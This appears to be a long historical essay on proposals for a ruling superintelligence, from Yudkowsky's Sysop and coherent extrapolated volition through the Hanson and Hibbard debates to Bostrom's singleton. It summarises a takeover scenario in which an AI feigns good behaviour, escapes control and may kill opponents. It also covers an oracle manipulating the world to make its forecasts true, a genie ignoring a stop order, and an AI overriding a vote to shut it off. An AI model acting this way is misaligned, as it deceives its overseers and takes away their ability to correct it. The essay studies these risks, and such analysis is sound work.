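Atkins said in August 2001 that the institute had removed nearly every reference to the Sysop from its website "months ago" and was talking about the Transition Guide instead. *Creating Friendly AI*, released that June, still described both. On 6 December, in another *Politics of Dancing* message, Yudkowsky (2001) wrote, "Consider the Sysop Scenario junked." He dropped it because too many people, including some senior Extropians, insisted on picturing a tribal chief who handed out favours. He did not withdraw the arguments about aggressors and hell polises. In the message about phobias, which he forwarded to the list the same day, he still valued the scenario as proof that war among superintelligences had at least one known solution.

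In his next proposal, *Coherent Extrapolated Volition* (2004), Yudkowsky was no longer sure that an AI should forbid every effect on a person without that person's consent. He also counted it as an advantage that humanity would never hand its destiny to "an external god", a phrase that describes the Sysop fairly well. He later advised readers to treat anything he had written in 2001 or earlier as the work of a different person with the same name.

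*The Sysop and the Cassandra* (2025) recounts, from one listener's memory, a talk in about 2001 at which Yudkowsky presented the Sysop to an audience of five. They were amused, and told him that a benevolent dictator is still a dictator. The piece contrasts the talk with his present call for a worldwide ban on superintelligence, and finds the same absolutism in both. This is partly right, since he already believed in 2001 that an unfriendly superintelligence loose on the internet would mean the loss of everything. But he was then far more hopeful about avoiding one. He expected a project to spend at most a tenth as many programmer-hours on Friendliness as on the rest of the AI. He also saw no way to make relinquishment work. Its supporters said that "we" must give up the technology, but he thought humanity was not united enough for there to be a "we", which a worldwide ban would also require.

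## Coherent extrapolated volition and the dispute over a single winning project, 2003–2008

The Sysop was a guess about what a Friendly AI would do with the world. In *Coherent Extrapolated Volition* (CEV), written in May 2004, Yudkowsky turned to how such an AI should work out what people want from it. He thought this question was easier than how to build an AI that wouldn't accidentally wipe out humanity, and he compared the two to explaining why you want to fly to London and explaining how a Boeing 747 works. The easier question was also more fun to argue about, so to limit the distraction he made members of his mailing list donate $10 to the Singularity Institute for 48 hours' permission to speculate about what the AI would decide, or $1,000 for permission until the Singularity.

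### From a diamond in a box to the wishes of humanity

In an example of Yudkowsky's, Fred wants a diamond that is in one of two boxes. He asks for box A, but the diamond is in box B. Yudkowsky calls box A Fred's decision and box B his volition, meaning what he would choose if he knew where the diamond was. Coherent extrapolated volition (CEV) extends this idea to everyone alive. The AI would estimate what people would want "if we knew more, thought faster, were more the people we wished we were" and had grown up further together.

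Knowing more corrects mistakes of fact, such as Fred's. Thinking faster also includes thinking better. Someone who plans to reach a banana with an elaborate system of ropes and sticks might find a simpler method after another week's thought. The next condition deals with wishes that people would rather not have. Suppose Fred says he wants to kill Steve because Steve is a danger to others, but his real motive is hatred. Fred also believes that hatred never justifies killing. The AI would leave the murder out of Fred's volition, because a Fred with less hatred would be horrified by it. Growing up together matters because people change one another's minds, so the AI has to predict their conversations as well as what each would conclude alone.

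The AI then has to combine several billion of these predictions. Yudkowsky wanted it to give less weight to wishes that were hard to predict, contradicted themselves, or would be hard to explain to the person as they are now. A strong, clear preference held by 10% of humanity might outweigh a weak, muddled one held by 60%. The AI would also need less agreement to prevent something than to make it happen. For example, it might find an 80% chance that people's distant future selves will value cheesecake enormously, for reasons nobody alive can follow. It should not fill people's lives with cheesecake on that basis, but it probably should stop anyone from destroying the cheesecakes that exist.

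If the predictions were too chaotic to combine, the AI should call a programmer or shut itself down, since humanity might not want anything coherent. Yudkowsky had some hope that it would, because the wishes of groups that hate each other cancel out, while those of people who loved everyone, such as Gandhi and Martin Luther King, add up. But a prejudice against one small group would also add up if most of the world shared it.

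The procedure outputs computer code. Yudkowsky called it an "initial dynamic", a program that runs first and whose main purpose is to write its own replacement. The replacement could be another superintelligence, a legislature, a constitution or nothing at all. In a June 2004 message, Yudkowsky explained that humanity's volition would itself make the decisions about the AI's code, rather than being an external goal for a separate AI to satisfy.

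He considered giving each person their own extrapolated wish instead, but thought this would be hard to undo. A collective procedure could still result in everyone being left alone, whereas billions of separate procedures could not change the rules that divided them, so any mistake the programmers made in those rules would be permanent.

Yudkowsky declared "Coherent Extrapolated Volition" obsolete two days after writing it, and left the announcement in the final version. He had confused a program for asking what people want with a description of a nice place to live. He now thought the rules for weighing agreement belonged mostly in the description. If the first program required compromise on everything, people could hardly ever remove that requirement, because removing it would also take a compromise. He kept the ideas of extrapolating what people want and of a program that replaces itself,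 but warned that he might scrap the whole proposal in 2005.

Yudkowsky was still sending readers to his paper on coherent extrapolated volition in 2008. *Reducing Long-Term Catastrophic Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, which he wrote with Shulman and colleagues in 2010, includes a simpler version of the idea without the name. They suggested that an AI might do what people would tell it to do if they had its knowledge, speed and ability to reflect on itself. They linked this to reflective equilibrium, the philosopher John Rawls's term for the state in which a person's principles and particular judgements agree after long thought.

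### Whose values, and whose permission

Any such plan raises the obvious suspicion that the programmers would impose their own values. Yudkowsky answered with a thought experiment about al-Qaeda programmers who are building a superintelligence and honestly want to avoid ruining the future. They would ignore him if he told them to be secular, just as he would ignore them if they told him to obey the Qur'an. But each side might accept the advice to distrust its present opinions and include the whole world in the extrapolation. Yudkowsky therefore proposed to follow that advice himself. He wrote that programmers were "ordinary shmucks" who deserved no bigger vote than anyone else.

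Yudkowsky refused to add a bill of rights for the same reason. One correspondent, Christian Rovner, was uneasy that 80% of extrapolated humanity might vote to disenfranchise the other 20%. Yudkowsky agreed this was a real possibility. He guessed that the replacement program would contain a bill of rights, but said if he wrote down ten rights himself, he would get at least three wrong.

The programmers could stop the project but not direct its outcome. Before the launch they could cancel everything, or appoint a "Last Judge" to look at the predicted outcome and answer only yes or no. If the first definition of what people want failed, they could try others, up to about three in total. Yudkowsky offered the information needed to pick one of three options, log₂ 3 or about 1.6 bits, as a measure of their influence over the future. That figure leaves out the much larger choice of which three definitions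 to write. He conceded elsewhere in the paper that "The decision to hand decisions to humanity is still a decision," and that different reasonable starting points might lead to different permanent results.

CEV is a fairly good answer to the charge that the builders would be imposing their values, but they would still launch the AI without asking anyone's permission. Everyone's wishes would count, but only as the AI predicted them. If seven people in ten voted to switch the AI off, it could keep running if it predicted that they would later be horrified by their choice. Yudkowsky expected direct voting to take over once people were wise enough for their votes to match their volitions. Until then the AI would have the final say, so it would govern, although he denied that it would be a god.

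Samantha Atkins, another correspondent, asked why humanity should accept a fix from outside instead of improving itself. Yudkowsky replied that the programmers and the institute's donors were human, so their success would count as humanity solving its own problems. This argument would also make any coup by citizens a form of self-government, because it treats what some members of a group do as the act of the whole group.

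### Hibbard's elected governments

Bill Hibbard, a computer scientist at the University of Wisconsin, had been calling for actual permission since the year before the CEV paper. In *Critique of the SIAI Guidelines on Friendly AI* (2003), he argued that researchers would have the breakthrough ideas but not control the results. The most powerful AIs would run on "the $5,000,000,000 computers owned by wealthy organizations", not a researcher's $5,000 desktop. Companies would build them to seek profit, and governments to seek political and military power. He thought only a strong public movement, acting through elected governments, could force both to protect everyone else.

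Yudkowsky replied the next day that there was "nothing to fight over". He argued that anyone who understood minds well enough to choose an AI's values could choose fair ones, and would hardly want anything "so small and mean" as profit or military power. Anyone without that understanding, he said, would lose control of the AI and die along with everyone else. But many physicists and chemists who understood their fields deeply have worked on weapons.

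Yudkowsky also listed and rejected six assumptions that he thought Hibbard was making. They were, roughly, that AIs are tools for their users' goals, that their power depends on computing resources, that everyone's AI improves at about the same rate, that anyone can give an AI any values, that officials can check those values, and that the public would have something to vote on. Hibbard told Yudkowsky that he had never called safe AI easy. But he maintained that officials could inspect AIs as they inspect nuclear plants, and that powerful organisations would get hold of any essential algorithm.

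Later that month Yudkowsky challenged Hibbard to name one specific regulation, in enforceable detail, that would help, saying that no supporter of regulation had ever done so. Hibbard produced a draft within three days. It required any machine that could learn and could perform more than about 10¹⁵ operations per second to start with human happiness as its only goal. Experts in human behaviour would train the machine to recognise happiness from faces, voices and body language.

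To enforce this strictly, Hibbard proposed that the government run the only large project, modeled on the Manhattan Project. Powerful chips would not work in large clusters without an inspection certificate, police would cultivate informers among AI designers, and treaties would set up international inspectors. A milder version would license private projects and place inspectors in their design teams. Hibbard admitted that he had no practical experience of regulation, and his numbers are now outdated. He thought chips of 10¹² operations per second would be plenty for home use, but a smartphone now exceeds that.

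Yudkowsky objected that an AI could satisfy the happiness rule with "quintillions of tiny little micromachined mannequins". The rule would seem to work until the AI was strong enough to replace people with dolls. Hibbard later answered that a superintelligence could surely tell a person from a doll. It could, but the difference may not matter to it if its goal is whatever the happiness detector accepts.

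The mannequin example is a stronger objection to Hibbard's choice of goal than to his use of inspectors, who could enforce a better rule if somebody found one. Yudkowsky doubted that anyone would find one soon. He knew of no guidelines that could make a project safe unless its researchers already understood enough to have written them. This argument also casts doubt on every project run by someone other than Yudkowsky, but it is a better argument against relying on inspectors than the mannequin example.

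In *Critique of the SIAI Collective Volition Theory*, a response to CEV, Hibbard (2005) found it hard to imagine that the institute would reach advanced AI before Google, IBM, Microsoft, the US Department of Defense or the Japanese government. Even if it did, he argued, the US government would take over the project. As a precedent, he cited the government's suppression of an encryption device that George Davida, a professor, tried to patent in 1977, though he acknowledged that the government had since more or less given up suppressing such work. Yudkowsky intended the AI to shut itself down if people's volitions did not converge. Hibbard objected that somebody else could then build a superintelligence by another method, and Yudkowsky had advised his readers to stay out of the politics that might prevent it.

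Much of this dispute was about how quickly a superintelligence would follow the first intelligent machines. Hibbard told Yudkowsky and the rest of the mailing list that it would take years or decades, long enough for voters to become alarmed and politicians to act. He accepted that regulation would come too late if the change happened very quickly.

### Could one project outrun the world?

The economist Robin Hanson made the fullest case against a quick victory by one small team. He and Yudkowsky wrote for the same blog, Overcoming Bias, and argued about it there in late 2008. Hanson and Yudkowsky (2013), in *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate*, republished the posts with the transcript of a live debate from 2011. ("Foom" is Yudkowsky's word for the sound of a very fast takeoff.)

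Hanson imagined a company called UberTool that uses its tools to make better tools and keeps the improvements secret until it can undercut most of the world's industries. He asked what would convince an investor that this had even a tiny chance of working. The closest real case he knew was Douglas Engelbart, who proposed in 1962 that a team could use computers to build better computer tools, then use those to build still better ones. In 1968 Engelbart's team demonstrated the mouse, video conferencing and hypertext, but it lost most of its funding a few years later and broke up. Hanson concluded that good tools need thousands of small insights, which usually come from a large community of builders and users.

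Hanson also drew on economic history, in which growth had sped up enormously three times, with the first humans, farming and industry. The first humans displaced all their rivals. Farming spread about half through farmers taking over land and half through neighbours copying and interbreeding with them. The places where industry began gained only a modest advantage, because they needed trading partners and others could copy them. Hanson attributed this decline in the first movers' advantage mainly to information leaking more easily, and he expected leaks to limit the next winner's advantage too.

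Yudkowsky thought these were the wrong examples because the human brain stayed the same throughout farming and industry. People improved their ploughs and later their computers, but not their brains. An AI that could rewrite its own code would have no such fixed part. He compared the difference to pushing a wheelbarrow. At a constant speed, the distance covered grows linearly. If the speed is proportional to the distance *x* already covered, then d*x*/d*t* = *kx*, and the distance grows exponentially.

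The wheelbarrow example doesn't quite support Yudkowsky's conclusion. The world economy already grows roughly exponentially, as Hanson pointed out, because many things in it speed one another up. For one project to overtake everyone else, its *k* would have to be far larger than the economy's, or keep rising.

Yudkowsky expected a self-improving AI either to stall or to take off, depending on whether it passed a threshold. If each improvement leads on average to 0.9 more, for example, a hundred improvements become a thousand in total, and then the process stops. If each leads to 1.1 more, the process continues until something else limits it. The dispute is largely about this number, which neither man could measure.

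Yudkowsky's evidence was that evolution had produced human intelligence under roughly constant pressure, without needing exponentially more time for each step. He also thought human reasoning had so many visible flaws that an AI could go well beyond it just by correcting them. Hanson replied that he could see that a car's bumper was too heavy without knowing how to make a car. He estimated that an AI that went from unimportant to ruling the world in a week would have to grow by twenty orders of magnitude, doubling every two and a half hours. Yudkowsky objected to the figure. He imagined that reaching the threshold would take some years of work, and that the AI would then grow by a factor of perhaps a hundred to a million before it had nanotechnology.

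In 2011 Yudkowsky adopted someone else's phrase for the scenario, "a brain in a box in a basement". AI projects of the time mostly rewrote code for themselves and borrowed little from one another, so he compared them to species that do not share genes. Hanson thought the scenario unlikely but was glad someone was working on it. A slower takeoff would give outsiders a chance to intervene. When Hanson suggested that the world might notice a two-year takeoff after one year and destroy the AI, Yudkowsky answered that keeping a secret for two years was difficult but "hardly unheard-of".

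### "A God to rule us all"

Hanson also disliked the outcome he thought this plan would lead to, in which a team of geniuses would build an AI that loved whatever they told it to love, and "a God to rule us all" would control the rest of history. Yudkowsky objected in *What I Think, If Not Why* that he instead pictured a superintelligence that would set up a world with better rules, fade into the background, "silent as the laws of Nature once were", and finally vanish when nobody needed it. He argued that if this was a god, then so was the present rule that people grow old and die. But this was only his personal hope, and he believed he was not allowed to program it in.

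Hanson answered that a wish to fulfil everyone's considered wishes was still Yudkowsky's own wish. He said many people would see an attempt to put it in charge of the world as "an act of war against them". Yudkowsky compared himself to someone who divides a pie into equal shares instead of taking all of it, but Hanson also objected that nobody had asked Yudkowsky to divide it.

Yudkowsky's deeper reply was that AI would give one project the option of ruling whether or not it wanted this, so the builders could only choose how to use their power. He asked Hanson how he would use unlimited power without taking over the world, and argued that if Hanson did nothing, he would be responsible for every evil he could have prevented. Hanson feared that such talk could cause the race it predicted, because people who expect a total war have a reason to start fighting one. In his view, trying to get that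 power was itself a choice, and the builders had no permission to make it.

Yudkowsky described what he would want if no AI could pull far ahead. Uploaded people might set up a "Constitutional operating system" for the world and control its master account by majority vote. Unlike CEV, this plan involves real votes. Even then, he wanted some central authority to prevent anything like the hell polises he had feared in 2001 and to keep rival powers from wasting the universe's resources on defence.

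### How the premises look in 2026

The story's basement setting has held up worst. Companies with enormous budgets lead the field, and OpenAI, Google and Anthropic have repeatedly overtaken one another with new models. Ideas have also spread between companies, much as Hanson expected. Google's rivals build on the transformer, a neural network design that Google researchers published in 2017.

Hibbard's five-billion-dollar computers now look modest beside the tens of billions of dollars that Microsoft, Google and Meta each spent in 2025 on data centres and other equipment. Of the six assumptions Yudkowsky rejected in 2003, the ones about computing power and similar rates of progress describe the industry fairly well so far. He expected safe AI to come from a few deep insights, but he also warned that people with huge computers might "brute-force" AI without understanding it, which is closer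 to what happened.

Governments have begun to regulate as well, though far less strictly than Hibbard proposed. The European Union's AI Act, adopted in 2024, requires developers of the most powerful general-purpose models to assess and reduce serious risks and to report serious incidents. Like Hibbard's draft, the Act uses a threshold of computing power to help identify which AIs need oversight.

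Yudkowsky's prediction that AI would speed up AI research has held up better. Programmers at the leading AI companies now use AI for much of their work, including writing code for the next models. The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, built its 2025 scenario *AI 2027* around this feedback. The feedback alone does not settle his argument with Hanson, who never denied that tools can improve tools but doubted that one team could keep the gains to itself. So far, several companies are making such gains at the same time.

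A close race today is also weaker evidence than it seems against the sudden lead Yudkowsky described, because that lead would appear only after an AI passed the threshold. Outsiders may not see the real gap between companies, because companies test and use new models internally before releasing them.

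## Bostrom's singleton and the sovereign AI, 2005–2014

Hanson and Yudkowsky argued about whether one AI project could overtake the world. Nick Bostrom, the founding director of the Future of Humanity Institute at Oxford University, had already asked the broader question of whether any single power, human or machine, would end up in charge. His 2005 paper *What is a Singleton?* answered that one probably would. In that paper, a superintelligent AI is only one of several ways this could happen, but it is the main one in *Superintelligence*, published nine years later.

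### The singleton hypothesis

Bostrom's first reason was a historical trend towards larger political units. People lived in bands of hunter-gatherers, then in chiefdoms, city-states and nation states, and have since added multinational organisations and regional alliances. If this trend continues, it ends in a single unit. But the trend is less regular than it looks, since the United Nations has grown from 51 members in 1945 to 193 now, largely because empires broke up.

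He also thought that some problems might be unsolvable while several independent powers share the top level. Arms races are expensive even without a war, and a country that stops alone puts itself at risk. In Hanson's model, rival colonists racing through space use up the resources they all depend on. Competition might even breed out whatever makes life worth living. Bostrom argued in "The Future of Human Evolution" that under certain conditions the only remedy would be a worldwide effort to change which kinds of beings prosper. Finally, one state or clique might get superintelligence first and use it against everyone else. The winner might then become a singleton, but one that already existed could have shared the benefits more fairly. Bostrom expected support for a singleton to grow if such problems became more pressing.

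The last part of the case is that surveillance, reliable lie detection, mind control and AI could all make a singleton easier to set up. Some of them could also stop any challenge from within, so Bostrom thought a singleton might last forever. Cryptography could have the opposite effect, at least on a singleton that needs strong central control.

The hypothesis is more likely to come true because it has no deadline. If the chance that a singleton forms were only 5% per century, the chance of at least one forming within 5,000 years would be about 92%. Whether that singleton would still exist depends on the claim about stability. If singletons also had a 5% chance per century of falling apart, the world would have one only about half the time.

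### Eggs in one basket

Bostrom's main objection to singletons was that if one goes bad, a whole civilisation goes bad with it. A badly run state has neighbours, who may overtake it, invade it, take in its emigrants or show its people that life could be better. East Germans could watch West German television. Nobody outside a bad singleton could do any of this. Bostrom suggested that a good singleton might keep a variety of societies within it as insurance, but this protects people only if the singleton leaves those societies alone after it has gone bad.

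He also acknowledged that a singleton might add a costly layer of bureaucracy, and that trying to create one by force could be dangerous while other powers are strong enough to fight back. He added that trying to prevent one could be dangerous too.

Several of the paper's routes don't require an AI takeover. Advanced societies might all come to hold the same basic values, and Bostrom counted those values and everyone who holds them as together forming a single agency. A self-enforcing moral code might spread if its followers treated one another better than they treated outsiders. Once enough people had joined, everyone else would benefit from joining too, provided the followers could detect cheats. A future catastrophe might also persuade governments to go further than they did with the League of Nations and the United Nations, which both came out of world wars.

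These routes differ greatly in who consents. Governments could debate a treaty before signing it, and could perhaps include a way to leave. A self-enforcing code has no ruler to overthrow, and those who join late may do so only because staying out has become too great a disadvantage.

### What a lead is worth

In *Superintelligence*, Bostrom concentrated on a faster route, in which one AI project gains a decisive strategic advantage. How much a lead matters depends on the speed of takeoff. If capability doubles every *d* months, a project that is *L* months ahead is 2 to the power *L*/*d* times as capable as its nearest rival. A six-month lead makes it about 1.4 times as capable if capability doubles yearly, and 64 times as capable if it doubles monthly.

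*Superintelligence 7* (Grace 2014) summarises Bostrom's examples as showing that leading projects have often been a few months to a few years ahead. The Soviet Union tested an atomic bomb 49 months after the United States, and the first American satellite followed Sputnik by four months. A four-month lead would hardly matter in a takeoff that lasted decades, but a takeoff that lasted weeks could be over before the second project began its own. Even if a rival's takeoff had begun, the rival might still be far behind when the leader reached superintelligence.

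Bostrom thought the winning project might be small if most of the necessary ideas were already public. Governments could monitor a large project or take it over, but might never notice a small one designed to be secret. He also noted that a project could be controlled by fewer people than worked on it.

Paul Christiano, an alignment researcher, replied in Grace's notes that new technologies usually spread. Their inventors sell or lease them because a technology is more useful when more people use it. To outcompete the rest of the world, a team with a billion-dollar budget would need to become something like 10,000 times more productive. With a six-month lead, its capability would have to double about every two weeks. Even then, its output would be only about $10 trillion, roughly an eighth of the world economy in 2014. Christiano considered such a jump conceivable but unlikely, and expected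 governments would be more likely to seize a company that rich than to lose a war to it.

Another participant objected that a project need not outproduce the world if it can defeat the world's armies. That is a fair point, but EA Forum's *Decisive strategic advantage* points out that domination may be much harder to achieve than the ability to destroy, because a ruler may also need to be safe from future attacks.

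The United States had the only atomic bombs from 1945 to 1949 and did not conquer the world. In 1946 it proposed to put nuclear technology under international control, but the Soviet Union refused because it expected the Western powers to outvote it. Bostrom thought that an AI would be more likely than a human group to use such a lead. One of his reasons, retold in Dialogue Review's *Superintelligent takeover*, is that people are reluctant to stake everything they have on a 50–50 chance of doubling it, while an AI that valued every extra unit of resources as much as the last would accept any odds better than even. An AI might also have no moral scruples, and no colleagues who feared being the next victims.

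This argument depends on what the AI wants. In his 2024 essay series *Otherness and control in the age of AGI*, the philosopher Joe Carlsmith wrote that an agent that values each additional resource less than the last has much less to gain from fighting for power. For example, an AI that wanted only to run one hospital well might have no use for resources far beyond what the hospital needs.

### The takeover scenario

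The book's takeover scenario has four phases, which Grace's reading group discussed in *Superintelligence 8*. First, researchers build a seed AI, which slowly becomes more useful for improving itself. In the second phase, the AI does most of the improving itself, and an intelligence explosion follows. It then makes a long-term plan, pretends to be nice, and escapes from human control if it needs to. Finally, it carries out the plan openly, perhaps beginning by killing the people who could oppose it.

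Bostrom listed six abilities that would help an AI take power, which he called superpowers: improving its own intelligence, planning, persuading people, hacking, inventing technology and making money. An AI has a superpower only if it is far better at that task than the rest of civilisation combined. It could start with just one, since an AI that is extremely good at AI research could give itself the social skills it lacks.

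Nobody authorises what happens after the first phase. People could most easily take the power back in the third phase, but they would also have the least reason to do so then, because the AI would be behaving well. If a government required years of good behaviour before trusting an AI, this one would be prepared to pass that test.

The computer scientist Ernest Davis questioned whether greater intelligence would bring so much power. Bostrom had argued that a fairly small increase in brain size and complexity gave humans their dominance over other animals. Davis answered that a much larger increase before humans appeared had produced no similar dominance. He added that a superintelligence might be to people what an elephant is to a mouse, and elephants do not govern mice. Grace suggested that human power might come mainly from passing on knowledge, though an AI could be very good at that too.

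The AI might also have human help. One reader compared it to the few hundred Spaniards who conquered the Aztec and Inca empires, and others replied that local allies and European diseases had helped the Spaniards. Daniel Kokotajlo, who later co-wrote *AI 2027*, answered in the comments on *Superintelligence 7* that an AI would have allies too. Its takeover might look like a world war between human factions, in which the AI advised one side and somehow ended up in charge. This version is easier to believe than a war of robots against humanity, because the AI doesn't need its own army. It also gives the AI some authorisation, though only from people who think they are using it.

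### Oracle, genie, sovereign and tool

Bostrom compared his four types of AI largely by how people might keep control of them. The types also give power to different people.

| Type | Who gains power if it works | What could still go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Oracle | Whoever may ask the questions | Its owner may put correct answers to bad use |
| Genie | Whoever may give the commands | Its owner may give a foolish or selfish command |
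| Sovereign | Whoever chooses its goals before launch | Its makers may get only one attempt |
| Tool | Whoever uses it | It may find a dangerous solution that nobody intended |

An oracle is the easiest to confine, because it only needs a channel for its answers. But anyone who could build a good oracle could probably also build a generally capable AI, so the world would not stay limited to oracles for long. Some later plans use oracles and genies as stages on the way to a sovereign.

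Bostrom worried that even a tool AI, which has no goals of its own, could produce harmful plans when it searches for solutions. Suppose a company asks its tool for the plan that would raise profits most, and the tool runs through billions of candidates. The best-scoring plan might involve deceiving the auditors. Bostrom therefore wrote in *Superintelligence* that an openly "agent-like structure" might make an AI more predictable and transparent. If its designers keep its goals separate from its beliefs, they at least know where to look for the goals.

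A genie and a sovereign are more alike than they seem. If a city told a genie to end its traffic jams, the genie would have to understand that nobody wants it to crush the cars, and the job might take ten years and thousands of decisions. During that time it would act much like a sovereign in charge of traffic. The mayor could order it to stop, but Bostrom thought this would work only if the genie still aimed to obey new orders. If its real goal had become finishing the previous order, it would ignore the mayor. Designers could also build a sovereign that obeys an order to stop, or that describes what it is about to do and waits for approval.

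Grace doubted that such a preview would help much. The future is too complicated to describe in full, so the AI would have to choose what to mention. It could warn the mayor about something it suspected he might dislike, but if it was wrong about his values and didn't know it, it would leave out what he needed to hear. Approval also takes time, so an AI that kept asking for it might lose out to one that didn't.

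Bostrom did not think the sovereign was clearly the most dangerous type. A genie leaves everyone dependent on its owner's character, whereas a sovereign's makers could lock in goals that benefit everybody, perhaps before they know who will gain from them, though they would also lock in any mistake in those goals.

### Who benefits and who consents

Near the end of the book, Bostrom proposed the common good principle, which says that people should develop superintelligence only for the benefit of all humanity and in the service of widely shared ethical ideals. One of his arguments was that everybody on Earth would share the risk, including people who had never heard of the project, so in fairness everybody should also share any gains. A company could start by promising to distribute any profits above, say, a trillion dollars a year to all of humanity. The promise would cost the company almost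 nothing at first, because it would probably never earn that much. Bostrom hoped that such voluntary commitments might later become laws and treaties.

The principle specifies who should benefit but not who has to agree. A company could launch a sovereign without telling anybody and still satisfy it, if the AI served everyone well. Yudkowsky's coherent extrapolated volition, which Bostrom discussed at length, has the same gap, since it relies on predicting people's wishes rather than asking them to vote.

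Brundage (2015), in *Taking superintelligence seriously*, accepted that superintelligence could pose grave risks but criticised Bostrom's book for treating human values as something to discover mechanically. He thought people should work out their values through inclusive deliberation. In his view, asking people is part of finding the right answer, so even a perfect prediction of what they would decide could not replace asking them. Bostrom could reply that a fast takeoff might leave no time to deliberate, but this is a reason to deliberate before anyone builds the AI.

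### Moloch and the Gardener

The psychiatrist Scott Alexander brought the coordination argument to many more readers with *Meditations on Moloch* (Alexander 2014), an essay he published on his blog that July, the month *Superintelligence* appeared in Britain. Moloch, a god of child sacrifice whom Alexander borrowed from an Allen Ginsberg poem, stands for competition that makes people give up what they value to keep up with each other.

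One of Alexander's examples is a lake with 1,000 fish farms that would each earn $1,000 a month in clean water. Each farm's pollution costs every farm $1 a month, so if they all pollute, they all earn nothing. A filter costs $300 a month, and if every farm runs one, each earns $700. But an owner who switches his filter off earns $999 while the others drop to $699, so soon everybody has switched theirs off.

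A government can order the owners to use filters, but Alexander argued that this only moves the problem from the owners to countries, because a well-run country still has to compete with ruthless ones. He concluded that people must "install a Gardener over the entire universe who optimizes for human values". The Gardener would be a superintelligence. Drawing on Bostrom's book, Alexander hoped that the first superintelligence might improve so quickly that no rival could catch up.

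Alexander also described the opposite kind of singleton, an imaginary country where everyone must give themselves electric shocks for eight hours a day and kill anyone who refuses, complains or fails to enforce the rules. Everybody hates the system, but nobody dares to stop first, so it continues without a dictator. It is an example of Bostrom's self-enforcing code, but with terrible rules.

Nintil's *Slaying Alexander's Moloch* replies that people escape such traps all the time. Somebody in the shock country would tell their family over dinner that the rules are absurd. The family would not kill them, and the idea would spread from one group of friends to the next. Companies can cooperate too, as PayPal and X.com did when they merged in 2000 after wearing themselves out competing. These cases show that traps are often weaker than they look in theory, but most of the cases involve people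 who trust each other or can sign an enforceable contract. Rival states building superintelligence may have neither trust nor a way to enforce agreements. Nintil also thought arms races were, if anything, easing, but military spending has risen worldwide since.

Carlsmith instead objected that Alexander had warned "you risk Stalin" by putting one person in charge of everything, and then chose to run that risk. Carlsmith also thought it an open question how badly good values do in competition, and how well superintelligent minds would coordinate without a ruler. If they could make reliable agreements, several of them might control an arms race among themselves, which would weaken the case for a Gardener.

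Alexander had some sympathy for the argument that a monarch stands above all competition, but real monarchs need generals and officials to obey them. A superintelligence like his Gardener would come much closer, because it could run the army and the civil service by itself. That would also remove a check on bad government, since some very bad governments have fallen when generals refused to fire on a crowd.

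The expectation of a single winner later spread well beyond philosophers and bloggers. Palladium's *God Hates Singletons* (2023) treats it as a sincere belief of the AI alignment community, and cites a 2019 interview in which Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, suggested his firm might "capture the light cone of all future value". The light cone is everything a signal from Earth could ever reach.

### Bostrom's later views

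In "The Vulnerable World Hypothesis" (2019), Bostrom argued for much stronger global authority on grounds that did not depend on AI. If some future technology let almost anyone destroy a city, he argued, civilisation might survive only with very effective policing and a way to solve the worst global coordination problems. "Public Policy and Superintelligent AI" (2016), by Bostrom, Dafoe and Flynn, was less drastic and described considerations that deserve extra weight in long-term AI policy, whatever policies a government starts with.

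Bostrom's most detailed recent proposal, *Open Global Investment as a Governance Model for AGI* (2025), relies on stock markets. He suggested that one or more companies could develop AI of human level or beyond under rules set by a government, while people all over the world buy their shares. Stronger corporate governance and protection against expropriation would give investors some security, and countries could add international agreements where feasible. In a preamble, Bostrom called the model "basically the status quo", or at least something the status quo imperfectly approximates. He offered it for comparison with ideas such as a new Manhattan Project, and was not strongly convinced that it was best.

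According to *Open Global Investment*, an outside summary, Bostrom considers the model robust because it uses property rights that people have already tested. The plan involves more actual consent than secretly launching a sovereign would, since investors choose to buy and governments choose the rules. But shareholders usually vote in proportion to what they own, and someone with no savings gets no vote. The plan also deals much more with who owns the companies that build the AI than with who would rule once a superintelligence existed.

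Bostrom has also become readier to accept risk. Mindplex's *Bostrom on AI development* (2026) contrasts the caution of his 2014 book with "Optimal Timing for Superintelligence", a 2026 working paper that compares building superintelligence to a risky operation on a patient who will otherwise die. Under many of the assumptions he tried, the best course was to reach the capability quickly and then pause briefly before full deployment. Most of the benefit comes from longer lives. International Business Times UK's *Former Oxford Philosopher Nick Bostrom Says AI Superintelligence Could Extend Human Lifespans* (2026) reports his estimate that average life expectancy could reach 1,200 to 1,400 years. People would live roughly that long on average if their yearly risk of death stayed at that of a healthy young adult, about 1 in 1,400.

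With such numbers, a simple calculation favours enormous risks. Someone with 40 years left who could gain 1,400 would live longer on average by taking the risk, even if the chance of dying in the attempt were 97%. The result changes if future generations count. In *Superintelligence*, Bostrom estimated that the reachable universe could support at least 10⁵⁸ human lives in simulated form, and on that scale even a tiny reduction in the risk of extinction is worth a long delay. The 2026 paper deliberately considers only people who already exist. It also doesn't solve the problem of consent, because nobody could opt out of this risk the way a patient can refuse an operation.

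Bostrom now writes on his website that superintelligence is "presumably not very far off", and that people mostly spent the years since his book "on the couch munching potato chips". His paper "AI Creation and the Cosmic Host" suggests that the preferences of powers elsewhere in the cosmos, or agreements between them, may amount to norms that matter for how people build AI. If so, even an AI that nobody on Earth could challenge might have to take those powers into account.

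## Limited AIs first, a sovereign later, 2012–2025

The makers of a sovereign may get only one attempt, because a sovereign with the wrong goals would probably resist correction. From about 2011, several writers suggested starting with something easier, a weaker or more obedient AI that people could use to make the world safer, or at least to learn how to build a sovereign properly. Once the emergency was over, people could decide whether they wanted a sovereign at all, and with what goals.

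In these two-stage plans, the AI that stops a disaster would not need to know what humanity wants for the rest of time, unlike the Sysop or an AI running CEV. But somebody has to be in charge between the two stages, and the plans differ mostly in who that would be.

### Oracles

The most modest candidate for a first stage is an oracle, an AI that only answers questions. In *Thinking inside the box* (2012), Armstrong, Sandberg and Bostrom thought an oracle might be safer than an AI free to act, but still potentially dangerous. They found difficulties with boxing it, resetting it and controlling its goals.

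In *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs*, the pseudonymous essayist Gwern lists ways an oracle's answers could go wrong even if it never leaves its box. It might steer its users towards easy questions, or change the world so that its answers are more likely to be right. For example, an oracle that forecasts grain prices would make fewer mistakes if it persuaded the government to fix those prices.

Even a perfectly honest oracle would leave everyone else's AI projects untouched. In *Responses to catastrophic AGI risk*, Sotala and Yampolskiy (2014) counted oracles among the more promising measures for the medium term and preferred other methods, such as teaching an AI human values, for the long term. They said people often forget that making only some AIs safe is not enough, and that a plan also needs a way to make nearly all the others safe or stop them from doing much harm. An oracle's owners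 could ask it for such a way, perhaps in the form of blueprints for a more active machine, but they would then have to decide whether to build that machine.

### The AI Nanny

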